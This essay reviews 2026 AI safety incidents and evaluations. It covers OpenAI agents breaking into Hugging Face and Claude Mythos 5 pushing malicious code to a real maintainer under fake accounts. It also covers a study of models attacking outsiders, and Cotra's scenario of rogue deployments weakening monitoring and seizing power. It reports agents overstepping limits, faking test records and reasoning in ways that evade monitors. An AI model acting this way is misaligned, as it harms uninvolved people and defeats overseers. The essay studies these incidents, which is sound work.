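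The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and people were slow to stop them. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Activity fell on 12 July because many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. By OpenAI's account, agents then compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents. The model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

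A sceptic can point out that the agents were only trying to get a passing score, often on a task with no legitimate solution. METR thinks that safeguards OpenAI had turned off for the test would probably have blocked many of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked, but the examples METR found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the break-in at Hugging Face probably counts as a deviation.

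Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, was much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra thought that within another six months, agents could probably set up a rogue deployment, in which they keep running secretly inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research as staff handed over more of the work. If governments and armies depended on the same systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power.

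In the comments, a reader listed possible routes to a takeover, including superhuman persuasion and a robot coup, and doubted that most would be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied only to the secret deployment. Cotra's forecast runs to about the end of February 2027, so it is too early to judge. A third reader wondered why OpenAI hadn't tested the agents on machines with no connection to the internet or each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI was wrong to regard the problem as mostly prosaic.

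Cotra has good evidence that misbehaviour has grown in scale, cooperation and ambition. But "more than halfway" is not a probability, and the remaining part includes the hardest steps, which are hiding from people who are actively looking and taking power from governments. METR's investigation doesn't settle whether agents would attempt these steps, because its agreed scope excluded whether agents would do more serious harm in other circumstances. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

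### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a test. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without the usual cyber safeguards.

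UK AISI identified unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, mostly from one sustained effort by Mythos 5. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no real-world harm.

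In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident to test how much that belief mattered. The researchers took a summary of the model's earlier work from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to make up the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer.

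After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample with all 16 additions. When the researchers also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

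The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and an opportunity to attack somebody else.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
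| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates come from hacking tasks in which the models had no cyber safeguards and started with a record of failed attempts, so they are not rates for ordinary use. A sceptic can also point to the newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, as a sign that developers can correct such behaviour within months.

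One objection is that the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising the test, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 held back mainly due to practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

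The study also gives a reason to doubt that people will notice misbehaviour in time. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them most often. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept these arguments. For that reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company.

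Such incidents seem to be rare, at least as far as investigators can tell. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems, and no others of similar severity. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, which happened in January and which Anthropic discovered only in August. Further incidents followed in October, when agents in another organisation's alignment test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

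All this is evidence of misbehaviour and imperfect monitoring, but it is far less serious than an existential catastrophe. For example, the maintainer defeated Mythos 5's attack by declining a code change.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR addressed the risk of catastrophe more directly in October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It based this rating on several claims, including that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment.

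Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

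Reviewers who had seen unflattering evidence and distrusted much of the company's reasoning still thought a catastrophe unlikely, which gives sceptics some encouragement. A worried reader would reply that limited capabilities only keep AI safe temporarily.

The worried reader has the stronger argument on the Future Fund's question, because the fund asked about the risk given AGI. An argument that rests on what AI systems cannot do is much weaker under that assumption. Low risk from the models of July 2026 is compatible with either a 3% or a 50% chance of catastrophe after AGI. METR gives qualified support to squek's title as a claim about those models alone.

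How long the limits will last depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR examined this in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with access to extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Squek had expected progress to stay slow enough for people to remain involved. People may still have to approve each training run, but if AI does more of the research between runs, they will have less time to find out what is wrong with the last model before they build the next.
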